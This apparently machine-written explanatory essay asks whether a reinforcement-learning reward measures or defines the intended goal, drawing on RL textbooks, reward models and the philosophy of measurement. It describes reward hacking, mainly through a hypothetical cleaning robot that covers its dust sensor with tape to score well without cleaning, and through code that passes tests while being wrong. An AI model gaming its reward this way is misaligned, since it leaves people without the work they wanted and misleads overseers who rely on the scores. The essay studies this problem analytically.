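# Is a reward signal a measurement of the intended goal or the definition of it?

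## Rewards and the goals behind them

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that it more often takes the kinds of action that earned high rewards. Engineers have used it to train programs that play backgammon, robots that walk and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. In each case someone has to decide which behaviour earns which reward, usually with a purpose in mind, such as winning a game, getting a robot across the room or helping a user.

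A reward signal can be understood as a measurement of the intended goal or as the definition of it. A measurement, like a thermometer reading, can be wrong because it estimates something that would be the same whatever the instrument showed. A definition is more like the scoring in basketball, where a shot from behind the arc is worth three points because the rules say so. If rewards work this way, they can't be inaccurate, though people may still wish for a different game.

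### How reinforcement learning works

The standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2nd ed., 2018), explains the basic setup in its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, using a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. At each step the robot's control program, the agent, receives a description of its situation, the state, which here is just whether the battery is high or low. The agent then picks an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to the charger. One step later it receives a reward, which is +1 for each can, −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, and 0 otherwise.

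A policy gives the probability that the agent will take each action in each state. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward, where "expected" means averaged over chance outcomes. Since some tasks never end, the total usually gives later rewards less weight. It is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the tenth reward is multiplied by about 0.39.

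The value function gives the expected total reward from each state onward under a given policy, which explains why a good policy often passes up the next reward. Suppose a search finds two cans on average and waiting brings one. Searching on a high battery leaves it low half the time, searching on a low battery strands the robot three times in ten, with a reward of −3, and future rewards are discounted by γ = 0.9 per step. With the battery low, searching has an expected next reward of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, while recharging has 0. But if the robot acts optimally afterwards, the expected total is about 12.0 for searching and 12.4 for recharging, so the robot should recharge.

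An estimate of value can be wrong because future rewards determine the correct value. Sutton and Barto therefore call rewards primary and values secondary in their opening chapter, *Introduction*, since values are predictions of rewards. The mathematics contains no similar standard for the reward itself, so if a reward can be wrong, the standard for judging it has to come from outside the formalism.

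Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the user's request plus the text so far, the actions are the next pieces of text, and the reward often arrives only once, for the finished response. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes a common method that samples several attempts at the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each. Training then makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The training program uses the reward to change the model's internal weights, and the text that the model reads need not mention the reward.

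### Where the numbers come from

The reward signal is the number that a learning system receives. It comes from a reward function, the rule or code that assigns a reward to each situation or output. Developers today build reward functions from hand-written rules, models of human judgement and automatic checks, often in combination.

Rules are the oldest source of rewards. Sutton and Barto mention rewarding a robot that is learning to walk in proportion to its forward motion, and giving a robot in a maze −1 for every step it spends there. Developers of language models still write such rules. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes training on 56,339 prompts with explicit constraints that a simple program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The paper treats the program's result as ground truth, and it is hard to think of any other standard for whether a response meets a word limit.

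Nobody knows how to write a rule like that for helpfulness, so developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. Its score then serves as the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and most of the field call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual version, the reward model gives each response a single score. If two responses score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores mean 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 means about 88 per cent. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. *C2* (2026) describes reward models as "learned proxies for human preferences".

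When a task has a checkable outcome, developers can replace human judges with a program, such as a test suite for code, an answer key for mathematics, or a proof checker for formal proofs. *DCRL* (2026) groups such checks with hand-written rules because both are fixed programs. But a keyword rule scores a feature that the designer chose in advance, while a test suite runs the code and scores what it does.

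Developers like these checks because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, a program that runs tests "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can". *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason, that noise from a trained reward model could swamp the training signal. According to DeepSeek's own report, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company left neural reward models out of its R1-Zero model's reinforcement learning for fear of reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal.

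Even a reward that cannot be won by flattery may check for the wrong thing. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trained AI agents to follow rules of conduct, using a program that refused any action against the rules. The paper warns that such a reward is "exact with respect to its predicates, not to the author's intent". When the researchers replayed the untrained model's attempts through the program, it refused some legitimate actions in travel, banking and office tasks. In 26 of the 71 training runs that completed the task but counted as violations, the program had wrongly refused a legitimate action. The problem also occurs in mathematics. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another language model, found that using a model to verify answers in science and mathematics gave results 2 per cent better on average than using a standard answer-matching program.

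Describing rewards in terms of noise and wrongful refusals treats them as measurements, like thermometer readings. *GLM-5* describes a precaution that does the same. Its developers built over 10,000 coding environments with automatic checks, but the sandbox that ran the model's code sometimes crashed for reasons unrelated to the code. They discarded those results because the crashes reflected "environment instability rather than the model's capability". A defender of the basketball comparison could reply that a broken scoreboard also shows the wrong score, because the rules fix the score and the board only displays it. On that account, the reward function defines the goal, and a particular reward signal can misstate it.

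Calling some scores errors does not show that the scores measure an independent fact. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies rewards for open-ended answers. A judge marks each answer yes or no against a list of weighted criteria, and the reward is the weighted sum of the verdicts divided by the total positive weight. To find out how often the training judge errs, the paper compares its verdicts with those of a "golden" verifier. This is sensible, but it only compares one scoring procedure with another and does not establish whether the golden verifier is itself right about anything.

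### Definition and communication in one textbook

Sutton and Barto describe the reward signal in both ways. In the chapter *Introduction*, they write that it "defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem" and that the agent's sole objective is to maximize its total reward over the long run. Two chapters later, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they call it "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved".

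Sutton and Barto write that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", because a reward signal can communicate the wrong goal. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even when doing so loses the game, and so miss "the real goal" of winning. If the reward signal defined the only goal, that program would have succeeded completely.

A reward signal can be both a definition and a measurement if it defines the reinforcement learning problem and measures the designer's intended goal. The reward is part of the mathematical problem, so changing it changes the problem. This is why Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, where the agent cannot alter it at will. The designer may still set a problem whose solution is not what they wanted. Sutton and Barto's textbook also contains a stronger thesis, the reward hypothesis, which holds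 that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be captured as maximizing expected total reward. Still, defining the problem does not by itself determine what the designer wanted or what the finished system will aim at.

### Two goals and four claims

The intended goal is what the designers want the system to achieve, if they want something definite. The pursued goal is what the system's choices aim at, whether or not anyone intended it. Whether reward measures or defines the goal is therefore a separate question for each. In both cases, the definition view is that the reward defines the goal, and the evidence view is that the reward is fallible evidence about a goal distinct from it.

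| | Definition view | Evidence view |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the designers want from the system is whatever earns the most reward. No further fact exists for the reward to get wrong. | The designers want something distinct from reward, and the reward is fallible evidence about it. |
| Pursued goal | What the trained system aims at is reward. | The trained system aims at something distinct from reward, and the reward is its evidence about that thing. |

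The two claims in each row cannot both be true, but both may be false. A position on one row does not imply a position on the other.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes the view that a reward function is evidence about the intended goal. It distinguishes the reward function r that the designers write down from the true one, r*, and calls r coherent if r = E[r* | r]. This means that, given what the designers wrote, the true worth of an outcome is on average what they wrote. Like a well-calibrated weather forecast, a coherent reward function is right on average but can be badly wrong in a particular case. The definition is useful only if r* is something other than r.

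*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) defends the evidence view of the pursued goal in human and animal minds. In standard reinforcement learning, reward both corrects the learner's estimates and is what the learner tries to obtain. De Font-Reaulx argues that in natural agents the signal corrects the estimates, but the target is a hidden quantity about which the signal is evidence. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) rejects both claims in the lower row, arguing that reward shapes a system's habits of thought without thereby becoming what the system pursues. One can also reject both claims in the upper row by holding that the designers never had a determinate goal and that writing down a reward did not give them one.

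A common worry about AI is that designers will specify a reward that imperfectly estimates what they want, and the system will treat that estimate as its entire goal. This worry combines the evidence view of the intended goal with the definition view of the pursued goal.

Anyone who thinks the reward defines the goal also has to say which rewards define it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks proofs that a program is correct, and used the verifier to assign the reward. On problems kept out of training, the average reward peaked at 0.581 at step 430 and fell to 0.539 by the end of the run, when the model was earning 0.752 on its training problems. The training after step 430 may have helped if the goal is reward on the training problems, but it did harm if the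 goal is whatever the verifier would award on new problems. The rewards received in training are consistent with either goal.

### The cleaning robot

Suppose the owner of a one-room flat wants a clean floor and has a robot to clean it. A sensor on the robot's front measures the dust on the patch of floor ahead, on a scale from 0 (no dust) to 10. Once a minute, the reward function negates the sensor's reading, so a reading of 6 gives a reward of −6.

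Suppose the readings start at 6 and the robot can spend an hour in one of three ways. It can clean the room, so that the readings fall by one each minute until they reach 0 and stay there, for a total reward (without discounting) of −21. It can drive to a corner that happens to be clean and park facing it, which gives two readings of 6 on the way and then zeros, for a total of −12. Or it can press its front against a strip of tape that sticks to the lens, which gives one reading of 6 and then zeros, for a total of −6. The tape earns the most reward and cleaning the least, but the owner would rank cleaning first and the other two about equally.

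On the evidence view, the sensor reading measures how clean the floor is, and the sensor has failed as an instrument because it samples one patch at a time and registers nothing through tape. The remedy is a better instrument. On the definition view, the reading defines what the robot is for, so the taped robot did its job better than the others, and an owner who complains is asking for a different job. An operationalist, who holds that a quantity is nothing over and above the procedure used to measure it, might accept this conclusion. To others it sounds perverse, largely because anyone can look at the floor. A goal such as "a helpful answer" can't be checked so directly, and a reward model's score may be the most exact statement of that goal that anybody has.

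The answer affects what it means for designers to revise a reward. If the owner adds a second sensor under the sofa, then on the evidence view its readings are more information about the same goal, and disagreement between the sensors is a sign that something is wrong. On the definition view, the owner has replaced one goal with another, and the old sensor was never wrong.

The distinction between measurement and definition matters at least as much for the goal the robot pursues. Covering the lens helps a robot that aims at low readings, but not one that aims at a clean floor and treats the readings as evidence, because a covered lens gives no information about dust. If both robots were trained in evenly dusty rooms with no tape to put over the lens, cleaning was the only way to lower the readings, so they may have behaved identically and earned the same rewards. The owner could not then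 tell from the training records which robot is now in the flat.

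## Realism and operationalism about measurement

The robot's owner can check the dust sensor by looking at the floor. Scientists often have no separate way to check a measurement, and for about a century they and philosophers have disagreed about what an instrument could get wrong in such cases. Realists about measurement hold that measuring estimates a quantity that does not depend on the procedure. On their view, a rod has some length, compared with the standard metre, whether or not anyone measures it. Operationalists deny that there is a length independent of the procedure that the result could be wrong about.

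The quantity can be mental as well as physical. Eran Tal explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* that realists count a mental attribute as objective if it does not depend on the beliefs or methods of the people measuring it. So a realist can treat what an owner wants from a robot as something to measure, as long as the owner wants something definite.

### Bridgman's two lengths

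The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. All the known gauges broke down at such pressures, so he had to devise new ones with no old one to check them against, as Hasok Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Einstein's special theory of relativity had also unsettled Bridgman. Physicists had spoken confidently of distant events happening at the same time, but Einstein saw that this has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to tell whether they do.

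Bridgman (1927), in *The logic of modern physics*, concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. To measure a house lot, one lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and repeats, counting how many times it fits. The procedure includes precautions, such as a correction if the rod is not at its standard temperature. For a large tract of land, surveyors measure one base line with a tape, sight distant points from both ends of it and work out the other distances from the angles. This method assumes that light travels in straight lines and that light beams obey Euclid's geometry. Astronomers can find the distance to the moon by timing a light signal there and back.

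Bridgman called length measured with rods "tactual" and length measured with light "optical". He held that, strictly, they are two concepts and should have two names. People can use one name because nobody has found a numerical difference between the two where both procedures work.

Problems arise when people apply a concept beyond the range of its measurement procedure. Physicists couldn't measure an electron's diameter with a rod, so they calculated it by putting experimental data into the equations of electrodynamics, assuming that the equations hold at that scale. Testing this assumption would have required an independent measurement of length at the same scale, and there was none. Bridgman called the places where one procedure takes over from another "joints", and warned that more accurate experiments might show that the two procedures disagree. He considered a question meaningless if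 no procedure could answer it. One example is whether everything in the solar system, including measuring rods, is changing size together.

Bridgman later wrote that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff", meaning that a word can still sound meaningful where the procedure that defines it no longer applies. Reward models similarly return a score for any text, even one unlike any that people compared in the training data. On Bridgman's view, a score for such an unfamiliar text has no meaning yet, so it is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

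### Objections to operationalism

The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that if a procedure defines a quantity, it is automatically a valid way of measuring that quantity. If an intelligence test defined intelligence, asking whether it really measures intelligence would be like asking whether bishops in chess really move diagonally. Yet psychologists ask this about their tests, and the theory of construct validity developed around that question.

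An operationalist can accept this, as a defender of the basketball comparison would. Accepting it is harder for Bridgman, because he required a new procedure to match the old one wherever both work. If the new procedure defines a new quantity, it is hard to see why its results should match anything. Bridgman's own reason for the requirement was convenience. Chang argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that anyone who reduces meaning entirely to measuring procedures has no grounds for demanding such a match.

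Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected in 1966 that concepts would multiply if each measuring procedure defined its own. Mercury, alcohol and gas thermometers would measure three different temperatures, and every new instrument would add another. A science that looks for simple laws connecting a few quantities would make little progress. In the same way, every retrained reward model would define a new goal. Bridgman answered that scientists should show by experiment, rather than assume, that two procedures measure the same thing. That is reasonable advice, but two procedures can't measure the same thing if a concept is synonymous with its procedure.

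Bridgman also never settled what counts as an operation. He included calculations on paper and mental acts such as counting. The physicist Henry Margenau replied that operationalism becomes trivial if it admits all of these and too restrictive if it admits only laboratory procedures. If looking at the floor and judging it clean counts as an operation, an operationalist can say that the owner's judgement defines "clean" and that the sensor is a convenient substitute for it. So operationalism about goals does not by itself imply the definition view, which still needs an argument that the reward function, out of all the procedures for judging the robot's work, is the one that defines the goal.

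### Definitions that scientists can revise

In 1938 Bridgman admitted that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and in 1953 he told a symposium that he had "created a Frankenstein". Others found more moderate uses for his idea.

Uljana Feest, a philosopher of science, argues that psychologists who used operational definitions did not generally intend them to capture a term's full meaning. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, measured hunger as the time since the last feeding, without denying that hunger is a feeling. On Feest's reading, such a definition specifies "partially and temporarily" how researchers will use a word, so that they can run an experiment. In an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, she gave the example of implicit memory, which researchers first identified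 as the kind of memory that priming tests reveal. In such a test, people recognize a word faster if they have seen it earlier, even if they do not remember seeing it. Researchers can revise this sort of definition in light of later findings and still be studying the same phenomenon.

Chang treats operationalism as advice on how to extend a concept safely. His example is Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century potter, whose kilns were too hot for any thermometer because mercury vaporized and glass melted. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks in great heat and based a temperature scale on the shrinkage, starting at red heat. He and others wanted to convert its readings to ordinary degrees, although a strict operationalist should have been satisfied with a new scale that had its own procedure and did not overlap with the old one. Wedgwood made the conversion using the expansion of silver, which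 overlapped with both scales, and got 21,877°F for his air furnace.

The chemist John Frederic Daniell did not believe Wedgwood's figures, which put the melting point of silver 4½ times higher than red heat. Anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, and the extra fuel and draught needed to melt it did not support such a figure either. Daniell could object without a better thermometer because he relied on burning, melting and other operations that are not measurements but still help to fix what "temperature" means at high heat. Developers can likewise question a helpfulness score without having a better one. If people who receive the highest-scoring answers keep coming back with the same question, something is probably wrong with the score.

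### Error, agreement and improvement

These milder views allow that a measurement can be wrong. Realists add that it can be wrong about something that exists independently of all measurement procedures. Tal's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their arguments, which start from what scientists do.

Scientists try to reduce errors in their measurements. For a realist, an error is the difference between the measured value and the real one, and without a real value it is unclear what the measured value differs from. An operationalist can answer that many errors are failures to follow the procedure, as when the rod slips or somebody loses count. But this does not cover errors people make while following the procedure correctly. If nobody knew that metal expands when warm, careful people with metal rods would all get the same wrong length on a hot day. A strict operationalist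 has to say that their length was right and that correcting for temperature means measuring a different quantity.

A better reply defines accuracy without mentioning true values. On this definition, which measurement scientists also use, a result is accurate if the values one can reasonably attribute to the quantity, given all the evidence, lie close together. The philosopher Paul Teller adds that the quantities physicists usually measure have no exact true value. "The velocity of sound in air", for example, does not refer to a single number, because air varies in temperature, pressure and composition. The argument from error therefore refutes the view that one procedure alone determines a quantity's value, but it does not establish realism, because we might be correcting the procedure against the rest of the evidence and not against a true value.

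Agreement between independent methods gives realists a better case. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) discusses Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, a chemist's standard amount of a substance. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin calculated it from the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron using drops of oil, then divided the charge of a mole of electrons by the result. The jiggling that Perrin used as evidence was a nuisance in Millikan's experiment. Other methods started from the glow of hot bodies or the blue of the sky. The values were similar, and none of the methods assumed the value in advance. Realists explain this agreement by saying that the methods all respond to the same fact.

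A strict operationalist can record the agreement as one more experimental result and a good reason to use a single name. Brian Ellis went further, holding that procedures that always put objects in the same order measure the same quantity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Both replies describe the agreement without explaining it. Even Bridgman looked beyond the definition in some cases. He thought the stress inside a solid body was physically real because people can detect it in ways that are not part of its definition, such as by its optical effects in transparent bodies or by the body's breaking.

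Critics of realism can also reply that scientists often produce agreement by adjusting their instruments. Official world time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, and the clocks that have kept closest to past averages get the most weight. Isaac answers that no choice of weights will make erratic clocks agree with high precision, so the weighting alone can't explain the agreement. That seems right, but inferring a common fact from agreement depends on the methods having different weaknesses. Three copies of the robot's dust sensor, all with tape over the lens, would agree perfectly. Two language models trained on much the same text could likewise agree about which answer is better because they share a bias.

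Realists also point out that instruments improve. If the choice of procedure were only a convention, replacing an old one would be no more progress than switching the side of the road people drive on. Early measurements of Avogadro's constant gave two or three significant figures, Millikan had four by 1911, and by 2014 physicists had at least nine. The operationalist's best reply is that precision only means getting the same result again, which implies nothing about a true value.

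Isaac accepts that definition of precision but argues that results can cluster ever more tightly on the number line only if the world is stable where the instruments probe it. His conclusion, which he calls "fixed point realism", is deliberately modest. It holds that successful measurement reveals stable points, such as the boiling point of water, and the distances between them, whatever theorists later decide temperature is. He also requires different methods to agree. This requirement is necessary because precise results can come from a sensor that isn't measuring anything, such as one covered with tape that shows 0 every time.

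The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the mole among the units that scientists now define by fixing the value of a constant, which for the mole is Avogadro's constant. Physicists had spent a century measuring that constant, and they chose the fixed value because their measurements had converged on it. Experiments can no longer show that the value is wrong, so a discrepant result must come from an error elsewhere, such as in the weighing or the purity of the sample. Developers who let a reward function define a task are making a similar decision, usually without such a long period of measurement first.

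### Choosing a thermometer

Before standard thermometers existed, nobody could check a new thermometer against the true temperature. Suppose someone fills one glass tube with mercury and another with alcohol, marks each liquid's level in a cold bath and in a hot one, and divides the space between the marks into 100 equal steps. In a lukewarm bath, the mercury might stand at 50 and the alcohol at 46. At most one of them is expanding evenly with temperature. Finding out which, if either, requires knowing the temperature, and that requires a reliable thermometer. Philosophers call this circularity the problem of coordination.

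The physicist Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 that there is no fact about whether two steps of temperature are equal until people choose a standard fluid for thermometers, and that this choice is a convention.

The choice of fluid was less free than Mach's answer suggests. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, notes that scientists settled on the expansion of air in the mid-nineteenth century, after detailed experiments showed that some fluids gave more reproducible results than others. If thermometers filled with the same fluid disagree with one another, the fluid is a poor standard, and scientists can discover this without knowing the true temperature.

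Chang's solution is that people improve the standard and the theory together, by repeated correction. They began with the feeling of hot and cold, noticed that fluids swell when things feel hotter, and built thermoscopes, which show changes in temperature but have no numbered scale. At first the main reason to trust a thermoscope was that it roughly agreed with what people felt. Later, people trusted the thermoscope even when it disagreed with what they felt. Isaac gives the example of caves, which are warmer in summer than in winter, though they feel colder. Numbered thermometers allowed scientists to test theories of heat more precisely, and better theories helped them build better thermometers. In each round, people kept most of their earlier judgements and used them to correct the rest.

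Chang denies that this progress consists in getting closer to the truth, because nobody can compare instruments and theories with the world without relying on some instrument or theory. Isaac accepts the history but thinks the stable points found along the way are features of the world, not of measurement practice.

Developers of reward models are in a similar position to the first users of thermoscopes. They accept a model because it mostly agrees with human judges, but sooner or later it disagrees with one of them. People came to trust the thermoscope over touch because it was more consistent across observers and places. It is less clear whether consistency is enough for a reward. Tal doubts that repeated correction can settle what questionnaires about well-being should measure, because that is partly an ethical question and the answer depends on the context. The same doubt may apply to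 helpfulness, which seems more like well-being than like temperature.

### Readings and results

Recent philosophers of measurement distinguish an instrument's indication from the measurement's outcome. The indication is the instrument's final state, such as the digits on its display. The outcome is a claim about the object, usually with a margin of uncertainty, such as that a stone has a mass of 20 grams, give or take 1. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires a model of how the instrument, the object and the surroundings interact, so people using different models can infer different outcomes from the same indication.

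Suppose strong sunlight adds 2 to the readings of the robot's dust sensor. At noon the sensor shows 6. An owner who knows about the sunlight's effect infers a dust level of 4, and an owner unaware of it infers 6. If the sensor shows 0 and the owner knows there is tape over the lens, the owner should infer only that the dust level is somewhere from 0 to 10.

The robot's training applies each reward as it comes, without any such inference. Any correction has to happen before the reward is applied, either in the reward function or by discarding the result. For example, GLM-5's developers discarded results from crashed sandboxes.

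An indication is a state of an instrument, so it is neither true nor false. Mistakes can arise when someone infers from a reward of −6 how dirty the floor was. Separating the steps in this inference helps locate the mistake. The sensor may be faulty, the owner may have forgotten to account for the sunlight, or the dust on one patch may be a poor guide to the state of the room.

### What a wrong reward would be

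The robot with tape over its lens collects a reward of 0 every minute in a dusty room. A strict operationalist can call that reward wrong only if something interfered with the designers' procedure, such as a loose wire that turned a reading of 6 into 0. Tape counts as interference if the procedure already included keeping the lens clear, as Bridgman's included correcting for the rod's temperature. If it did not, the reward was right, and designers who add the precaution afterwards are changing the goal. Alternatively, if the designers only ever tried the sensor with a clear lens, the operationalist can say that nobody has given a reading through tape a meaning. The reward is then neither right nor wrong, and there is no good reason to train on it.

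On a view like Feest's or Chang's, the reward function is a working definition of "clean", and designers can test it against the other ways people judge whether a floor is clean, such as wiping a finger along it or noticing that their socks have turned grey. The reward was wrong because it conflicted with most of those judgments, and a new reward function can be a better definition of the same thing. Someone who separates instrument indications from measurement outcomes will add that the 0 was only the state of a sensor, and that the mistake was taking it to show that the floor was clean.

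A realist holds that a reward for cleaning a floor is wrong if the floor is still dirty, even if nobody ever checks. This is hard to deny when the goal is removing dust. When the goal is a helpful answer, the realist must accept that every judge, test and reward model could give the same score and that the score could still be wrong, and must then explain what would make it wrong.

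## The view that reward defines the goal

If reward defines the goal, a score that every judge, test and reward model agrees on can't be wrong. The simplest argument for this view comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning:

1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.
2. The mathematics contains no other standard for calling a policy good or bad.
3. So the reward fixes what counts as success, and with it the goal.

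Both premises are true, but they concern the mathematical problem. The argument applies to the intended goal only if the designers have no standard apart from the reward. Points are the only measure of knowledge in the rules of a pub quiz, but the organizer can still think that the best-informed team came second.

The reward hypothesis, which Sutton stated in 2004, is the claim that every goal can be captured as maximizing expected total reward. If it is true, some reward function fully expresses the designers' goal, but the one they wrote may not. Similarly, everyone has a height in centimetres, but a passport can list the wrong number. The hypothesis even fits the view that reward is evidence of the goal, because it implies that there is a correct reward function which the written one may fail to match.

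The definition view needs the hypothesis all the same. If some goals correspond to no reward function, no reward can define them.

### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of the agent's observations and actions) and over lotteries between histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onward, the histories it tends to produce are preferred. The hypothesis is then that there is always a reward function that ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do.

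This is true if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness means that, given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity means that if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some lottery between those two is exactly as good as the banana.

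Bowling and colleagues call the fifth axiom temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, adding the same step, such as a minute of waiting, to the start of each of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ. This factor ranges from 0 to 1 and depends only on the added step. If γ is 1, someone who tosses a coin to choose between a good evening and a dull one doesn't care which of the two would start a minute late.

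A Markov reward function, in which each reward depends only on the current step, can express preferences if and only if they satisfy all five axioms. The first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The designer can then reward the agent after each step for the increase in the value of the history so far. But an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute that reward.

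Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to designers who have preferences about what a separate agent does. In both versions the preferences come first and the reward function represents them, so even if the hypothesis were completely vindicated, that would not show that rewards create goals. But the theorem also works in the other direction, so anyone who writes a Markov reward function ranks every pair of histories, including pairs they have never thought about. A defender of the definition view can say that the reward function defines at least the rankings the designers had not decided.

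### What the numbers define

Very different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose an office robot starts in the lobby and its task ends when it leaves the building. It gets a reward of 5 for going straight out. It gets 0 for going to the mailroom, then 10 for leaving from there with the post. If future rewards are discounted by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step, the mailroom route has a total of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it is better than going straight out. The table compares these rewards with three altered versions.

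| | Original | Doubled | Shaped | Reduced by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, lobby to exit | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward, lobby to mailroom | 0 | 0 | 7 | −5 |
| Reward, mailroom to exit | 10 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Total, straight out | 5 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Total, through the mailroom | 9 | 18 | 7 | −0.5 |

Doubling every reward doubles both totals without changing their order, and multiplying by any other positive number also preserves the order. The third column uses potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives each state a number called its potential, here 2 for the lobby, 10 for the mailroom and 0 for the exit. Each reward then goes up by γ times the potential of the new state and down by the potential of the old one. The reward for moving from the lobby to the mailroom becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the reward for moving from the mailroom to the exit becomes 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0.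 The mailroom's potential adds to the total when the robot enters and subtracts the same discounted amount when it leaves, so both totals fall by 2, the potential of the lobby.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping of this kind never changes which policies are optimal, and that adding anything else to the rewards may change them in some environment. In the last column, for example, subtracting 5 from every reward penalizes the longer route twice, so going straight out becomes the better choice. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores doesn't change which policies are optimal when each response receives only one score.

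Someone who looked at the shaped rewards one by one would think the robot's job was to reach the mailroom, while the original rewards suggest its job is to leave with the post. Yet the best route is the same under both, so a single reward, such as the −6 from the dust sensor, does not define a goal by itself. If rewards define a goal, they do so through comparisons between totals. A defender of the view can easily accept this, since doubling the value of every basket would not change the game of basketball either.

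It is less obvious which comparisons belong to the goal. If only the best route matters, the reward for going straight out could be anything below 9, including 4 or 5. But the choice between 4 and 5 changes the best route if the way to the mailroom is blocked half the time and a blocked robot stays in the lobby forever with no reward. Setting out for the mailroom is then worth 4.5 on average, so the robot should go straight out if the reward for that is 5 and try for the mailroom if it is 4.

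In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a designer can change the rewards without changing the goal, under different notions of a goal. If only the best policies in one known environment matter, the designer can change the rewards in many ways. If preferences over lotteries between complete histories matter too, the designer can only rescale the rewards, shape them with a potential that is the same in every starting state, or change them for steps that the agent can never reach. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the designer can only rescale the rewards, because the preferences also cover unfinished histories, and shaping can change how much reward those histories have earned. For example, a robot that has just entered the mailroom has earned 0 under the original rewards and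 7 under the shaped ones. So "the reward defines the goal" can mean at least three things, and two reward functions may define the same goal on the first reading but different goals on the other two.

Shaping is also an exception to Sutton and Barto's warning against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces. If the potential is the program's lead in pieces, the program receives a bonus for each capture, but all of the bonuses are deducted by the end of the game. Without discounting, a lost game with many captures then has the same total reward as any other lost game.

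### Goals that people stipulate

The definition view is most convincing when people have stipulated the goal. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto suggest rewarding a chess program with +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end of the game. The rules of chess define checkmate as a win, so nobody could discover that it wasn't one.

The rules of chess make checkmate a win whether or not anyone writes a reward function. If a programmer's code gave a reward of +1 for stalemate, which is a draw, players would say the code was wrong. A defender of the view that reward defines the goal can answer that a reward function without such bugs is the rule, and so is automatically valid.

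The rewards also set the value of a draw relative to a win or a loss, which the rules leave open. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, a certain draw is worth exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing. A program trained on them should therefore prefer a draw to a move that wins 30 per cent of the time and otherwise loses, which is worth −0.4 on average. A player who must win the last game to take the tournament would choose the risky move, because for that player a draw is about as bad as a loss. Here the choice of 0 for a draw defines part of the goal, although a designer with a tournament in mind could still choose the wrong value.

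A proof checker is at least as good an example. A formal system defines a proof as a text in which each line follows from earlier ones by the system's rules, and the checker tests whether each line does. If a checker that follows those rules accepts a text, the text is a proof of the formal statement. But the formal statement may not be the one the mathematician wanted. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes but mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd number". An AI system could earn the full reward with a correct proof about odd numbers, and the mathematician would still not have a proof about primes.

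Passing a test suite does much less to define "working code". Suppose a developer writes a function to identify leap years and tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. Code that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year. A developer who notices this will add 2100 to the tests and think of it as closing a gap, not changing the goal. People stipulated the leap year rule in the calendar, and the tests only sample that rule. A program verifier such as Dafny's can cover every year if the developer writes out the rule as a specification, but the developer can make a mistake in the specification, as the mathematician did in defining "prime".

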